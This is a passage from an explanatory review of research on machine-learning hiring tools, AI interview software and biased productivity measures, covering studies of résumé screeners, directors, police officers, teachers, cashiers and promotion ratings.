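The second method, which produced the 32 and 27 per cent, used the applicants who were interviewed to represent similar applicants who were not. Suppose 100 applicants have similar records, the recruiters interviewed five of them, and the company hired two. If a model would interview all 100, the method counts each of the five 20 times and predicts 40 hires. This is right only if the recruiters picked those five for reasons unrelated to how good they were. That assumption is more believable here than in most hiring, because the recruiters never met the applicants, saw no cover letters in most cases, and worked from a standard online form. But they saw some details that the models lacked, such as the name of a university where the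 models had only its rank.

The third method tested that assumption. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a fairly lenient recruiter passed 50 per cent more people than a fairly strict one. If recruiters could spot promise that the records miss, the applicants picked by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did no better, and perhaps slightly worse. The economists then looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. High scorers on the exploring model were also more likely than low scorers to be Black or Hispanic, while high scorers on the ordinary model were less likely to be.

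This makes bias reversal unlikely at this company, since the recruiters apparently knew little that was not in the records. The remaining problem was a shortage of records on Black and Hispanic workers, who together made up under 5 per cent of the company's hires. A model that only repeats what has worked before has little basis for choosing more of them.

The economists ran both models on past applications, so neither model affected who got an interview. They could update each model only with applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen, so the models learned more slowly than they would have in use. If competitors also adopted the exploring model, a company using it would have to compete with them for the same overlooked applicants.

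The evidence on job performance is limited because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating, too few to train a model on. The economists instead checked whether the existing scores were related to ratings and promotions. Applicants who scored highly on the model standing in for the recruiters were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating or a promotion. The résumé screeners' scores mostly had a positive relationship with top ratings, though it was not always distinguishable from chance, and a weaker one or none with promotions. These results don't support the idea that recruiters were passing over easy hires to find better workers. But the few people with ratings may differ from the rest, and managers' ratings can also be biased.

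### Whether exploring is a quota by another name

The exploring model used race, ethnicity and sex as predictors, which creates a legal problem. When the economists removed them, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. The Asian share rose the most, from 43 to 63 per cent. Being Asian had earned applicants little bonus because the trait was common, but once race was removed, their bonus depended on their education and work history, which varied more.

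The economists also tried an ordinary model with a quota that made its choices match the racial mix of the applicants. Only about 10 per cent of the people it chose would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate. The economists attribute this to timing, because applications arrive continuously and the quota made the model choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from each batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants on average, but the number varied a great deal from one period to the next.

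Unlike a quota, the bonus can also disappear. In a simulation, the economists steadily raised the quality of Black applicants until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model learned this quickly, while the ordinary model learned it much more slowly because it had been choosing hardly any Black applicants. When the economists lowered a group's quality instead, the exploring model chose fewer applicants from that group once the poor results came in.

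The ordinary model at this company and the one in Cowgill's experiment both outperformed the recruiters, but they had opposite effects on neglected groups. Under Cowgill's theory, the difference would come from how much the recruiters had already explored by accident. It could also arise because his model generally didn't use demographic data, or because his experiment added interviews without removing any. The two studies agree that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a more representative list, and that the model needs results for people the recruiters usually reject, whether those results come from recruiters' lapses or from an exploration bonus.

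### Software that conducts the interview

The next two field experiments, among the newest, test software that interviews applicants and passes the results to people, rather than a model trained on the employer's past decisions.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the larger experiment, run with a recruitment company that was filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, the 67,056 eligible ones were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. In every case, a human recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standard test and decided whether to make an offer.

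The company made offers to 9.73 per cent of applicants interviewed by the software and 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by people. Counting all applicants, those in the AI group were 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least a month. The retention advantage comes mostly from more offers and starts. Among people who had accepted an offer, the AI group was only 6 per cent more likely to still be employed after a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60 per cent of the company's recruiters had predicted worse interviews from the software and about half had predicted worse retention.

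Staying in a job for a month does not show that a worker will stay longer or does the job well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, notes that only some of the hires had performance records, and that these showed no significant difference between the groups. The latest version of the experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the hired workers' productivity. The software therefore appears to have found more workers of about the same quality. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the recruitment company, which supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

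The researchers think the benefit came from consistency. The software covered more of the required topics and drew out more of what recruiters look for, whereas interviews by different people vary with the interviewer. Fewer applicants also reported sex discrimination, 3.3 per cent against 6 per cent, though a survey answer is a weak measure of how people were treated. An employer that hopes to train a model later may still have a problem, because more consistent interviews improve the records of those selected but don't supply records of those the recruiters turn away.

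The smaller study, *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), comes from micro1, a recruitment platform that sells AI interviews and employs two of the researchers. In the study, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw the resulting report, while others saw only the résumé and its score. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiters had seen the report, passed 46 per cent of the candidates shortlisted with it and 29 per cent of those shortlisted without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so it is only just statistically significant. The recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumé scores, which suggests that they learned something new from it.

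Their second experiment added the AI interview to a real hiring process with 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job. The gap in pass rates was 20 percentage points, but with a standard error of 11.8 it could be due to chance. In both experiments the outcome was again an interviewer's judgment, and the researchers had no data on performance at work.

Three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview did not complete it. Sex, education and experience explained less than 1 per cent of who dropped out, and people who finished were more likely to report a new job five months later, even if they had failed the interview. Aka and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview selects people who are looking hard for work. They also describe a more harmful effect in an experiment by Avery and colleagues with about 3,000 applicants for American technology jobs. Requiring a recorded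 interview that AI would assess cut the number who continued by about 53 per cent, with the largest drops among women and the best-qualified applicants. A bonus for uncertainty cannot help applicants who drop out, and they leave no interview result or record of their work.

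## Hiring on measured performance: directors, police officers, teachers and service workers

The two résumé screeners in the previous section learnt from interviewers' decisions. Other researchers had records of how well company directors, police officers, teachers, shop workers and routine service workers did their jobs. In most of these studies, selection by a model or a test had better results than selection by people. But "better" meant something different in each study, and more accurate choices are not necessarily less prejudiced. Only the study of shop workers tracked the racial mix of new staff before and after the hiring method changed.

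### Directors and their shareholders

Shareholders vote on the directors of a listed company, but the board usually chooses the nominees, who rarely face a rival. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model could predict which nominees would turn out badly. They had voting records for 24,054 appointments of independent directors, who come from outside the company's management, at large American companies between 2000 and 2014.

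Directors act as a group, so outsiders can rarely see what any one of them contributed. The researchers measured performance by the votes at re-election instead. They took each new director's share of the vote, subtracted the average for everyone on the same ballot, and averaged the result over the director's first three years. A director who gets 92 per cent on a ballot that averages 95 per cent has a score of minus 3. The differences are small because support averages about 95 per cent, but earlier research had found that directors with relatively low support are more likely to leave the board or move to less prominent positions on it.

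The model used only facts that a nominating committee could have known at the time. The researchers trained it on appointments up to 2011 and tested it on those from 2012 to 2014. The directors with the lowest predicted support scored minus 3.1 on average, and those with the highest scored plus 1.2. An ordinary regression could not separate good nominees from bad ones. Investors also seemed to dislike directors with low predictions. Around the announcement, the company's shares fell 1.9 per cent relative to expectations if the new director was in the bottom tenth of predictions, and rose 0.75 per cent if in the top tenth.

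These predictions alone do not show that the boards were at fault. The outcome must be something the selectors did not decide, which is true of shareholders' votes. The model must also work without hindsight and on appointments it was not trained on, and this one did. Even so, a board could reply that nobody better was available, and because of the selective labels problem, its own records could not disprove that.

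Erel and colleagues compared each appointed director with other people who were available. For each appointment, they listed the directors who had joined the board of a smaller company within 100 miles and within a year, about 147 people on average. These people were willing to sit on a board in that area, and would probably have preferred the larger company, which tends to offer more money and prestige. The votes they received at the smaller company stood in for the votes they would have received at the larger one. The median director in the bottom tenth of predictions did better than only 23 per cent of the alternatives that the model rated most promising. The median director in the top tenth did better than 80 per cent of the alternatives it rated least promising. These comparisons cover only the extremes, but directors' rank among all the alternatives also rose with their predicted score.

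The last step compares the directors the boards should have avoided with the candidates they could have appointed. The first column below describes directors whom the model predicted would perform in the bottom tenth and who did. The second describes available candidates whom it predicted would perform in the top tenth.

| | Predictably poor choices | Promising alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 88% | 83% |
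| Boards they currently sit on | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Listed companies' boards they have ever sat on | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| On three or more boards at once | 56% | 15% |
| Size of professional network | 1,714 | 1,261 |
| Attended an Ivy League university | 15% | 15% |

Boards seem to have overrated connections and seats on other boards when choosing directors. A model trained to copy their choices would probably have given such candidates high scores, whereas the model trained to predict performance gave them low ones, and this difference shows where the boards erred. In this study, unlike at Kleinberg and colleagues' imaginary firm, changing the outcome that the model predicts exposes the selectors' error.

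The evidence on sex is weaker, because the gap between 88 and 83 per cent is small. In the data as a whole, 10.6 per cent of the men and 7.9 per cent of the women ended up in roughly the lowest tenth for shareholder support. On Becker's reasoning, this suggests women had to be better than men to get a seat. But some shareholders may have favoured women for other reasons. In 2010 ISS, a firm that advises institutions on how to vote, introduced guidelines backing proposals to put more women on boards. The researchers' predictors included sex and nationality but not race. Every alternative candidate had also been chosen by some board, so the study cannot show how people never invited onto a board would have done.

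The boards may have been mistaken, or they may have got what they wanted. Predictably poor choices were more common at companies whose rules protect managers from shareholders, and at companies where more of the directors had joined since the chief executive took office. These features did not help to explain poor choices that the model did not predict. Erel and colleagues think this points to a conflict of interest, in which managers and directors prefer newcomers who will not cause trouble. Boards that want compliant colleagues have no reason to follow the model's advice, though boards that were mistaken might welcome it.

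### Police officers and teachers

*Productivity and Selection of Human Capital with Machine Learning* (Chalfin, Danieli and colleagues, 2016) estimates what two public services could gain by choosing people differently. Two of the researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan, also co-wrote the paper about the imaginary firm.

The first service was the Philadelphia Police Department, for which the researchers had the application records of 1,949 officers who joined between 1991 and 1998. They also knew whether each officer had been involved in a shooting or drawn a complaint of physical or verbal abuse by 2000. The predictors included work history, arrests, military service and lie-detector results, but not race. The researchers calculated that replacing the tenth of officers whom their model rated riskiest with officers from the middle of its ranking would reduce shootings by 4.8 per cent (margin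 of error 0.2 to 8.8 per cent). Doing the same with the department's own ranking of its recruits would raise shootings by 1.5 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

These gains are modest. About 5 per cent of the officers, some 97 people, had been involved in a shooting, so a 4.8 per cent fall amounts to about five officers. In a supplemental appendix, Chalfin and colleagues examine eight kinds of misconduct and acknowledge that neither the model's ranking nor the department's predicts them well. The tenth of officers the model rated riskiest contained more offenders of every kind than the department's riskiest tenth, but only the differences for physical and verbal abuse were individually statistically significant. The complaints were allegations, and the records do not separate justified shootings from others.

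The model's predictions might also partly reflect where officers work rather than how they behave. If the department sent its best recruits to the hardest districts, those recruits would get into more trouble, and the department's ranking would look worse than it was. But the department sends all new officers to similar high-crime areas, so postings should matter least for the most recent recruits, and the model's advantage over the department's ranking was no smaller for them.

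Chalfin and colleagues had no outcomes for applicants whom the department rejected, so they could not say whom it should have picked from its original pool. Better choices from that pool might have improved the force at no cost. The researchers could only estimate the effect of replacing risky recruits with average ones, and the department might have to raise pay and attract more applicants to find those replacements. Chalfin and colleagues suggest that differences between interview teams could show whether staff used information that the records lack.

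Police work involves more than avoiding misconduct. Officers who stop more people may get into more confrontations, so a department that selects for a clean record could end up with officers who prevent less crime. The researchers call this omitted payoff bias, which arises when a model predicts one goal but the organisation has several. They could not test for it because they had no data on crime prevention. Of the officers in the data, 55 per cent were not white and a third were women, but the researchers did not report how their replacements would change those shares. The police study provides evidence of slightly better prediction, but it does not show whether the department's selectors were prejudiced. In later work, according to Arnold Ventures' *Using Data to Stop Police Misconduct Before It Starts*, Ludwig, Chalfin and Dylan Fitzpatrick argue for collecting more sophisticated data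 when people apply.

For teachers, the decision was whom to keep after a trial period. Chalfin and colleagues, like earlier researchers, found that information available at hiring reveals very little about who will teach well. They measured performance as a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, after adjusting for the pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics. The data covered 664 mathematics teachers and 707 English teachers of children aged about 9 to 14. The model used two years of test results, lesson observations and surveys to predict each teacher's effect in the third year. Because these teachers were already in the classroom, the lack of data on rejected applicants mattered much less than in the police study.

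If schools replaced the 10% of teachers the model rated lowest with average teachers, scores would rise by 0.017 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.011 in English, averaged over all pupils. The gain for pupils whose teacher changed would be ten times as large. Across all pupils, the gains would be 0.007 larger in mathematics and 0.006 larger in English than if schools replaced the teachers whom head teachers rated lowest. Chalfin and colleagues roughly estimate that using the model would be two or three times as cost-effective as cutting class sizes by a third. Much of the model's advantage came from using more past data. Its remaining gain over a simpler formula that also used two years of earlier scores was small enough to be due to chance. Chalfin and colleagues did not report whether head teachers had underrated any group of teachers.

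### Managers who overruled a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) studies 15 firms whose managers could ignore the predictions of a job test. The firms bought the same test from an outside company for one kind of low-skilled service job, which the researchers could not name but compare to data entry, marking standardised tests or working in a call centre. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. The test company rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier applicants' answers related to their later performance, above all how long they stayed.

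This study measured performance mainly by how long workers stayed. Half left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so turnover was expensive. Firms introduced the test at different places at different times, which let the researchers compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened stays by about a quarter. Workers rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

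Managers could still hire whomever they liked, and their exceptions are the most informative part of the study. Hoffman and colleagues describe what a manager gains by hiring someone as

(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression from the interview, and *k* is the weight the manager gives it. A manager with *k* near zero overrules the test only after learning something useful that it missed, so the exceptions should do well. A manager with a high *k* also makes many exceptions, but those people should do worse. The number of exceptions cannot separate the two kinds of manager, whereas the length of stay can.

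The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one who was not hired. They then divided the total by the largest number possible to get an exception rate. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five places, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each yellow was hired over seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the rate is 28 per cent. The average in the data was 22 per cent. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6 per cent less time, even when the researchers compared managers who worked at the same site and had similar applicants.

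Hoffman and colleagues could also partly check how rejected applicants would have done, because some people whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red applicant stayed about 14 per cent longer than that applicant, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed about 12 per cent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer, which could be chance. The comparison leaves out applicants who were never hired.

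The data did not include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had declined would count as an exception. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as openings. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. Six firms recorded output per hour, covering about a quarter of all the workers. Managers at those firms who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people.

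The researchers say that the managers were "biased or mistaken", but they had no data on race, sex or age. Their *b* could reflect dislike of a group, a preference for people from the same town, or too much trust in interviews. The study is good evidence that managers would have chosen better by following the test more closely. It does not show that they were prejudiced against women or minorities, or that the test would treat those groups more fairly.

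### Did a job test cost minority workers jobs?

In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) studied an American retailer with 1,363 stores that replaced paper forms with a computerised application between June 1999 and June 2000. The new application included a 100-question personality test, and store managers received each applicant's score and a colour rating. Managers still interviewed applicants and made the hiring decisions, but they hired almost nobody with a red score. The test's supplier provided the data, and Scarborough worked for its parent company. The researchers report that the data agreement did not restrict their conclusions.

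The study again measured performance by length of stay. Among the 33,924 workers hired during the study, the test increased the typical stay by 10 to 12 per cent. The researchers compared all the people each store hired under the old system with those it hired under the new one, so they did not need to know how rejected applicants would have performed.

Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants scored 0.12 below. Despite these gaps, using the test did not change the racial mix of new workers. Minority and white workers both stayed in their jobs longer, by similar amounts.

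Autor and Scarborough explain this by what managers already believed. In an invented example, applicants from one group would stay 100 days on average, those from another would stay 90, and managers know this from experience. They already allow for the gap when they judge an interview, which is a form of statistical discrimination. A test that shows the same gap doesn't change their view of either group, but it helps them tell the better applicants from the worse ones within each. If the managers had believed that both groups stay 100 days, the test would have lowered their opinion of the second group and led them to hire fewer of its members. If they had believed that the second group stays 80 days, they would have hired more.

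The unchanged racial mix therefore suggests that the managers' assessments of the groups matched the test's. Both could have been right, or both could have been wrong by the same amount. Autor and Scarborough concluded from fitting their model to the data that both were most plausibly right. This inference is less secure than the finding about hiring, because it depends on the model's assumptions and on length of stay being a fair measure for every group. The study shows that a more accurate test need not reduce minority hiring, even where minority applicants score lower. It provides no evidence that this test removed a prejudice, and if the researchers are right, the managers were not prejudiced on average.

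### Newer attempts to predict sales and quality

In *Decision Traces*, Shafiq (2026) linked application records to sales for 10,765 agents whom a large American insurer hired between 2022 and 2025. Success meant reaching a sales target. Of the 3,597 skills listed in the agents' profiles, none predicted success after a strict correction for the number of tests, and 30 were associated with failure. Among agents with insurance experience, 28 per cent reached the target, compared with 34 per cent of those without it. A personality test predicted success better than keywords did, but only 229 agents had both taken it and worked there long enough to be judged, and they worked where managers had chosen to use it. Shafiq's employer sells the scoring system that the insurer uses.

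Shafiq concludes that insurers should not screen on such keywords. However, the figures cover only the agents who were hired, and this can make a useful qualification look harmful. Suppose that half of applicants interview well, whether or not they have experience. Experienced applicants reach the target 40 per cent of the time if they interview well and 20 per cent if they do not. For inexperienced applicants the figures are 35 and 15 per cent, so experience helps in both cases. If recruiters hire every experienced applicant but only the inexperienced applicants who interview well, 30 per cent of the experienced agents reach the target, compared with 35 per cent of the others. A model trained on these agents would give applicants lower scores for having experience. Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal works the same way, with sex in the role that experience has here.

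Shafiq also calculates that requiring experience would have excluded 2,863 agents who brought in $17.7 million in premium credit. The insurer would have filled some of those places with other people, so it would have lost less than that.

*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) gives another reason not to train a screener on managers' opinions. Suppose an employer draws up a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, and a manager then picks from it. If the screener scores people the way the manager does, the manager will tend to reject the lower-scoring candidates who made the list because of the equal numbers. The paper therefore recommends choosing, between two equally accurate screeners, the one that agrees less with the manager. Training on the manager's scores increases that agreement. Reducing it too far, however, eventually makes the screener less accurate.

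### What an employer needs before it can try this

To train and test such a model, an employer needs data on many people doing the same job. The retailer had 33,924 new workers in nearly identical jobs over 17 months, and the 15 service firms together had more than 265,000. Chalfin and colleagues had data on fewer than 2,000 police officers, and could show that their model beat the department's ranking only for two of the eight kinds of misconduct, or when they pooled all eight. Small samples are a bigger problem when the outcome is rare, because a model learns most from the few people with that outcome.

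This approach also needs a record of what each person did. That was easy to collect in the service firms, where people worked alone at one task, but even there the test company had output data for only a quarter of the workers. Length of stay is easier to record and is a reasonable choice where turnover is the main cost, but someone can stay for years and do little. In a team, the employer may have to rely on other people's opinions, as the directors study did with shareholders' votes. Teachers are easier to compare if schools assign classes at random, because otherwise strong pupils make their teacher look better.

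The job has to stay much the same between the hires a model learns from and those it scores, and performance results have to be available soon enough to be useful. Shop workers in the retail study typically left within about 100 days, and nine in ten of the insurer's successful agents reached their target within 122 days. Scoring a director fully took three years. Erel and colleagues worried that a 2002 law on company boards had changed how companies chose directors, so they retrained their model without the earliest appointments and got similar results. An employer whose job descriptions change every year may not have enough comparable records to repeat that check.

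Hoffman and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to more skilled and complex jobs, where a manager's private impression may be more useful. They cite research on scientific grants in which expert reviewers picked up information about proposal quality that applicants' CVs lacked. The managers in their own study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

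## When the measure of productivity is itself biased

The shop workers, teachers and police officers in those studies worked with managers, colleagues and members of the public who could help or hinder them. The most serious objection to retraining a model on productivity is that if these people hold back a group of workers, the group produces less, and a model trained on output will rate its members as less able. Retraining would then remove the recruiters' prejudice from the outcome variable but introduce that of the managers.

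Sometimes the productivity record is wrong because a supervisor or customer gave good work a low rating. But the record can also be accurate, because workers produced less under people who treated them worse. An accurate record is harder to question. For example, the hospital program that used cost as a proxy for illness had correct cost figures.

### Cashiers and their managers

Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 supermarkets of a French chain. A computer program set the cashiers' shifts to match expected demand. Unlike senior staff, new cashiers could not ask for particular hours, so they worked for different managers on different days without choosing them. French law forbids asking people their ethnicity, so the economists had a specialist organisation classify the cashiers by name. The minority group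 was the 28 per cent with North African or sub-Saharan African names.

The managers took an Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted French and North African names and adjectives for good and bad employees on a screen as fast as possible. A manager who sorted faster when North African names shared a side of the screen with words like "incompetent" got a higher bias score. By the usual thresholds, 66 per cent of the managers had a moderate to severe bias and 9 per cent had little or none.

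Biased managers may also be worse managers in general, so Glover and colleagues measured how much minority cashiers' work changed from one manager to another and subtracted the change for other cashiers. Under a manager one standard deviation more biased, minority cashiers were about 1 percentage point more likely to be absent, compared with an average absence rate of 1.6 per cent. They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute (the average was about 18.5) and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers (the average was 29). They also worked 3.3 fewer minutes on the days they came in, mainly because they stayed on less often after their shifts. Glover and colleagues estimate that, without the bias, minority cashiers would have worked and earned 2.5 per cent more.

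The biased managers do not seem to have been openly hostile. In a later telephone survey, minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them, and said the managers gave them less cleaning, the least pleasant task. Minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers in general scanned 1.5 more items a minute under managers they remembered. The economists conclude that biased managers mostly interacted less with minority staff, who then made less effort. This explanation is less certain than the effect on performance, because only half of the cashiers answered the survey and memory is a rough measure of contact. If it is right, an employer could have this problem without receiving any complaints.

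The bias scores are noisy too. When people take such a test twice, their scores correlate at only about 0.56, and this noise probably makes the measured effects too small. The managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so some may have formed their associations because minority staff had worked badly for them. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot rule it out.

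### An accurate prediction of an unfair result

Suppose that everyone in two equally able groups, A and B, would produce 100 units under a fair manager. Half of each group works for biased managers, under whom members of B lose 10 units and members of A lose nothing. The firm's records then look like this:

| | Under fair managers | Under biased managers | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
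| Group B | 100 | 90 | 95 |

A model that uses group as a predictor will score group A at 100 and group B at 95. Without that predictor, it will give everyone the same score, unless surnames or addresses act as proxies for group. The prediction of 95 will match held-out records, because members of B continue to produce 95 at this firm.

Now suppose that applicants differ, and that a test shows what each would produce under a fair manager. The firm hires anyone whose predicted output is at least 110. A member of A needs a test score of 110, but a member of B needs 115, because the model subtracts 5 from the scores of B members. A member of B hired with a score of 115 produces 115 under a fair manager and 105 under a biased one. The average is 110, the same as for a member of A hired with a score of 110. The outcome test therefore shows no discrimination, although the firm has rejected members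 of B who scored as high as members of A it hired.

The supermarkets' figures fit this pattern. Glover and colleagues combined their measures into an estimate of customers served per day, and found that minority cashiers served 2 per cent more than the others overall, a difference that could be due to chance. On days with unbiased managers they served 9 per cent more. Minority cashiers were also more likely to have been educated beyond high school, 16 per cent against 5. The economists think the chain probably set a higher bar for minority applicants because bias had lowered the output of earlier minority hires. They did not observe whom the chain rejected, so the evidence is indirect. The managers in the study rarely took part in hiring, which the central office and each store's chief cashier handled. The higher bar could therefore have been set by people who had no prejudice of their own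 and relied on accurate figures.

The score of 95 is a correct forecast of what an employer will get from members of B only as long as the employer leaves the biased managers as they are. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews et al., 2024) describes the same feedback loop in lending. A bank that charges some borrowers more makes them more likely to default, then uses a model trained on those defaults to justify refusing people like them. In the supermarkets, the effect of biased managers was concentrated in stores with fewer minority staff. If that relationship is causal, a firm that hires fewer members of B because of the model's scores will lower its own forecast for those who remain.

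Open hostility would distort length of stay, the measure that the retailer and the service firms in the previous section used. If supervisors harass women until they resign, the records will show that women leave early, and the model will give female applicants lower scores because it predicts they will quit. Women who hear about the harassment may stop applying. Fawkes and colleagues point out that such a firm can then look fair when an auditor compares its hires with its applicants.

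### Performance and "potential"

Ratings reflect the opinions of the people who give them. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) uses data on 29,809 management-track employees of a large North American retail chain. Each year, supervisors rated these employees low, medium or high on past performance and on potential, a forecast of what they could contribute. Many large organisations use this scheme, known as the Nine Box grid. The employees did not see their ratings.

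Women made up 48 per cent of the chain's department managers, 35 per cent of its store managers and 14 per cent of its district managers. The same employees' records would teach a model different things about women, depending on the outcome variable:

| Outcome variable | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Potential rating | 28 per cent less likely to get the top rating |
| Promotion | 13 per cent less likely in a given year |
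| Performance rating | 7 per cent more likely to get the top rating |
| Staying with the company | Yearly rate of leaving 2 to 3 percentage points lower |

Differences in potential ratings accounted for 53 per cent of the promotion gap. The share fell to 33 per cent after Benson and colleagues controlled for performance ratings, age, length of service, race and workplace. Other causes therefore also contribute to the gap, and the potential ratings may reflect some of them.

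Women's later performance did not justify their lower potential ratings. When the economists compared men and women with the same performance and potential ratings, the women had slightly higher performance ratings a year later, by about 0.03 points on a three-point scale, whether or not they had been promoted. The supervisors nevertheless rated the women's potential lower again.

They also looked for people at the margin, as the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters did. When the chain promotes many people with a given job title in one year, some get a promotion they would have missed in a year with fewer promotions. Among these employees, women later got better ratings than men, which suggests that the women had faced a higher bar. This evidence is weak. In their *Supplemental Appendix for "Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (2025), women at the margin are rated 0.03 points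 above others in the same job and men 0.02 points below, and either difference could be zero.

Some of the gap does seem to come from women turning promotions down when the job requires a move to another state. For those promotions, potential ratings explain only about an eighth of the gap. But nine in ten promotions were within the same state, where the gap was smaller and the ratings explained nearly 80 per cent of it. The appendix tests whether supervisors inflated women's performance ratings, using 1,062 workers who had both ratings and sales figures. Women's sales per hour, relative to their targets, were about 10 per cent higher than men's. Their performance ratings were also higher, but their potential ratings were lower.

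In the summary published with their data in December 2025, Benson and colleagues attribute the gap in potential ratings between men and women to stereotyping and strategic retention. Men whom the chain passed over for promotion were 32 per cent more likely than usual to leave, compared with 12 per cent for women. Supervisors seem to have given men higher potential ratings partly to keep them. But the supervisors' own estimates of who might leave explain only 12 to 14 per cent of the gap. A model trained on those ratings would learn to favour people who threaten to quit, which is not a measure of ability.

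### Customers, clients and shifts

Customers' ratings can reflect prejudice from outside the firm. Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, studied an online gig-work platform. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work* reports that, across nearly 70,000 ratings, white workers averaged 4.79 stars out of five and non-white workers 4.72. Because of this small gap, non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned.

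The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, without announcing the change. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. They think the simpler question made customers consider only whether the work was good, which left less room for subtle bias. In follow-up experiments with the five-star scale, customers who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings.

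A platform that trains a model on customer ratings could therefore reduce the bias easily by changing the question it asks customers. The customers may be as prejudiced as before, and a two-point scale will hide real differences between good and very good workers. But Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports that 85 per cent of customers already gave five stars, so the platform lost little detail.

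Output also depends on the work managers assign. In the French supermarkets, cashiers scanned 1.2 fewer items a minute on the few Sundays when they worked. The chain's scheduling program spread unpopular shifts around, but at a firm that gave most of the Sundays to one group, that group would look slow. In professional jobs, the clients or projects people are given can have the same effect. Bircan, Friebel and Stahl, in *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, analysed more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution and found that the choice of team leaders was crucial in explaining why women won fewer promotions early in their careers. If that institution trained a model to predict how many projects each person had led, the model would again be predicting managers' decisions.

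### Correcting the measure

Comparing only workers who have the same manager removes differences between strict and generous managers, but it does not help if a manager treats two groups differently. In the invented firm, members of A and B produce the same under fair managers and differ by 10 under biased ones, so the average gap between people with the same manager is still 5. At the retail chain, the gap in potential ratings was 0.083 points overall and 0.066 among people rated by the same manager.

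The employer could instead look for managers under whom group B falls unusually far behind. If it assigns workers to managers roughly at random, differences in ability cannot explain why the gap varies from manager to manager. But Glover and colleagues had an average of only six new cashiers per manager, probably fewer than two of them from a minority, so they could compare only groups of managers, not individual ones. And if every manager lowered group B's measured productivity by at least 5 units, even the fairest manager would make its members look worse than they are.

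Adjusting for assignments works better when the productivity gap comes from the work people are assigned. Suppose that half of group B, but nobody in group A, works quiet shifts, on which anyone would produce 10 fewer units. The recorded averages are again 100 for A and 95 for B, but comparing people on the same shifts closes the gap. The retail chain made a similar adjustment when its head office set sales targets according to the location, the month and the exact shifts.

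Adjustment can also hide bias, as with the mark for "good fit" in the worked example. Benson and colleagues left job level out of their main comparisons because being held back from higher jobs was part of what they were studying. At the financial institution, comparing only team leaders would miss the women who weren't picked to lead a team.

Counts are usually safer than ratings, because a supervisor cannot mark down the number of items a cashier scans. But a manager can still cause a cashier to scan fewer items, as happened in the supermarkets, and customers can refuse to buy, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' example of the white salespeople. Some ratings are also worse than others. At the retail chain, women were ahead on both sales and performance ratings, and behind only when supervisors had to forecast their future performance.

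Using several measures helps most when they have different sources. In the supermarkets, absence, scanning speed and time worked all agreed because the same managers affected all of them. At the retail chain, promotions agree with potential ratings partly because the company consults the ratings when deciding whom to promote. For the same reason, the check in *Hiring as Exploration*, which compared the screeners' scores with job ratings and promotions, is less independent than it looks.

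A biased measure may still be useful as a predictor, since a model that is given each person's group can learn to discount the measure, as with the managers who gave every woman the lowest rating. But this requires an outcome unaffected by the bias. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, teachers' recommendation letters underrate students of one race. A model can correct for that if it is trained to predict the students' later college grades, but not if it is trained to predict the letters themselves.

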